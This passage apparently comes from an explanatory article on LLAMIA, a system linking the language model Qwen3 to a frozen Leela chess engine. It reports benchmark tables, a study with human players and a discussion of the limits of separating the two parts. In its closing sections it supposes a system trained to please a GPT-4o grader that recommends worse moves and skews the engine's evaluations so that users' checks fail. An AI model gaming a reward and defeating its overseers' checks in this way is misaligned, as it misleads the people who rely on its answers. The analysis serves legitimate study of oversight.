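| Moves in unusual conditions | % predicted | 34 | 43 | 39 | 49 |
| Puzzle difficulty | Rank correlation × 100 | 38 | 58 | 45 | 71 |
| Puzzle interest | Rank correlation × 100 | 5 | 38 | 8 | 52 |
| Explaining a move | Overlap with human wording | 25.7 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
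| Commentary on a game | GPT-4o's grade × 100 | 23 | 52 | 40 | 75 |

LLAMIA won every comparison, and its smallest version beat the largest text-only version on all six tasks. From 4 to 14 billion parameters, its lead over the text-only models grew on five tasks and shrank by one point on ordinary players' moves, so a larger language model did not make up for the information they lacked. GPT-5, a more capable model that consulted Leela through text, scored only 10 on puzzle interest.

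The benefit came from the content of the extra tokens. When the researchers swapped some of them for tokens from unrelated positions, scores fell towards the text-only level. Some results differ between the paper's tables. For example, the largest LLAMIA model scores 49 on unusual conditions in one table and 57 in another, though it beats the text-only version in both.

The study is weaker evidence against text in general, because its text-only design used a fixed summary of about 150 tokens. A fuller summary could have listed the probability of every legal move. Cui and colleagues had found that carefully revised descriptions helped the language model o3 as much as the engine's full analysis did. Longer or better text might therefore produce some of LLAMIA's gains.

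Twelve strong players also compared commentary from the two largest versions, and preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgements. In a second test, which depended less on taste, the players read the commentary and estimated who was winning. In simple positions, the correlation between their estimates and Stockfish's was 0.82 with LLAMIA's commentary and 0.79 with the text-only version's. In complicated positions, it was 0.69 with LLAMIA's and 0.28 with the text-only version's. LLAMIA's commentary evidently helped the players understand the position.

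The model of human behaviour was still outside the engine. When S I and colleagues trained a small network to predict human behaviour from Leela's internal state alone, it matched only 14% of ordinary players' moves and couldn't predict puzzle interest at all. The information about people came mainly from Qwen3 and its training. LLAMIA connected Qwen3 more closely to the engine by giving it more detail from Leela's analysis, but passed no information about people back to Leela.

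### The limits of separation

Freezing the core prevents its evaluations from drifting towards what users like to hear, but users still deal with the whole product. The language layer interprets the question, selects which results to mention and sets how confident the answer sounds. An accurate engine could make a misleading answer more persuasive by supplying true figures in support. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about systems that combine great technical ability with a good model of people, and a language model connected to a strong engine has both, even if they are in separate files.

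A user can guard against this by inspecting what passed between the two parts, which is possible with a Wolfram|Alpha query or a list of chess moves but not with LLAMIA's 32 tokens. The user can still run Leela on the same position, but can't easily tell what information Qwen3 used from Leela's internal state. But the less readable design is commercially attractive. It scored higher, and the largest version answered in 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 for text only, because it called the engine less often.

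A developer could end the separation by training the engine and the language model together. In LLAMIA's second stage, the training signal passes from the reward through Qwen3 to the connecting network but does not reach Leela. If it did, training would also change the engine in whatever way raised the reward, which for commentary was a grade from GPT-4o.

Suppose a quiet move gives White a 60% chance of winning and a spectacular sacrifice gives 55%, but the grader gives higher scores to commentary that recommends sacrifices. If Leela is frozen, Qwen3 might learn to recommend the sacrifice, but a reader who checked Leela's evaluation would see that the quiet move was better. If Leela were trained too, it could learn to output 65% for the sacrifice. The evaluation would then agree with the commentary, and the reader could no longer use it to notice the mistake.

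GPT-4o, which graded the commentary, also relied on Leela's best lines so that it could judge the chess as well as the prose. If those lines had come from a copy of Leela that the same training was changing, the evidence would have shifted along with the commentary. Joint training might also weaken the engine's play, as happened with the attuned agent, a version of Leela that Hamade and colleagues retrained to suit a weak partner.

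Keeping an untouched copy of the core for checking would preserve much of the benefit of separation. This version of Leela has 240 million parameters, less than 2% of the number in the largest Qwen3 model in the study, so a second copy would need little extra memory or compute. Users could catch a false evaluation by checking it against the copy, but only if they thought to ask about that move. The copy couldn't show them that the language layer had left out a better move or misunderstood the question.
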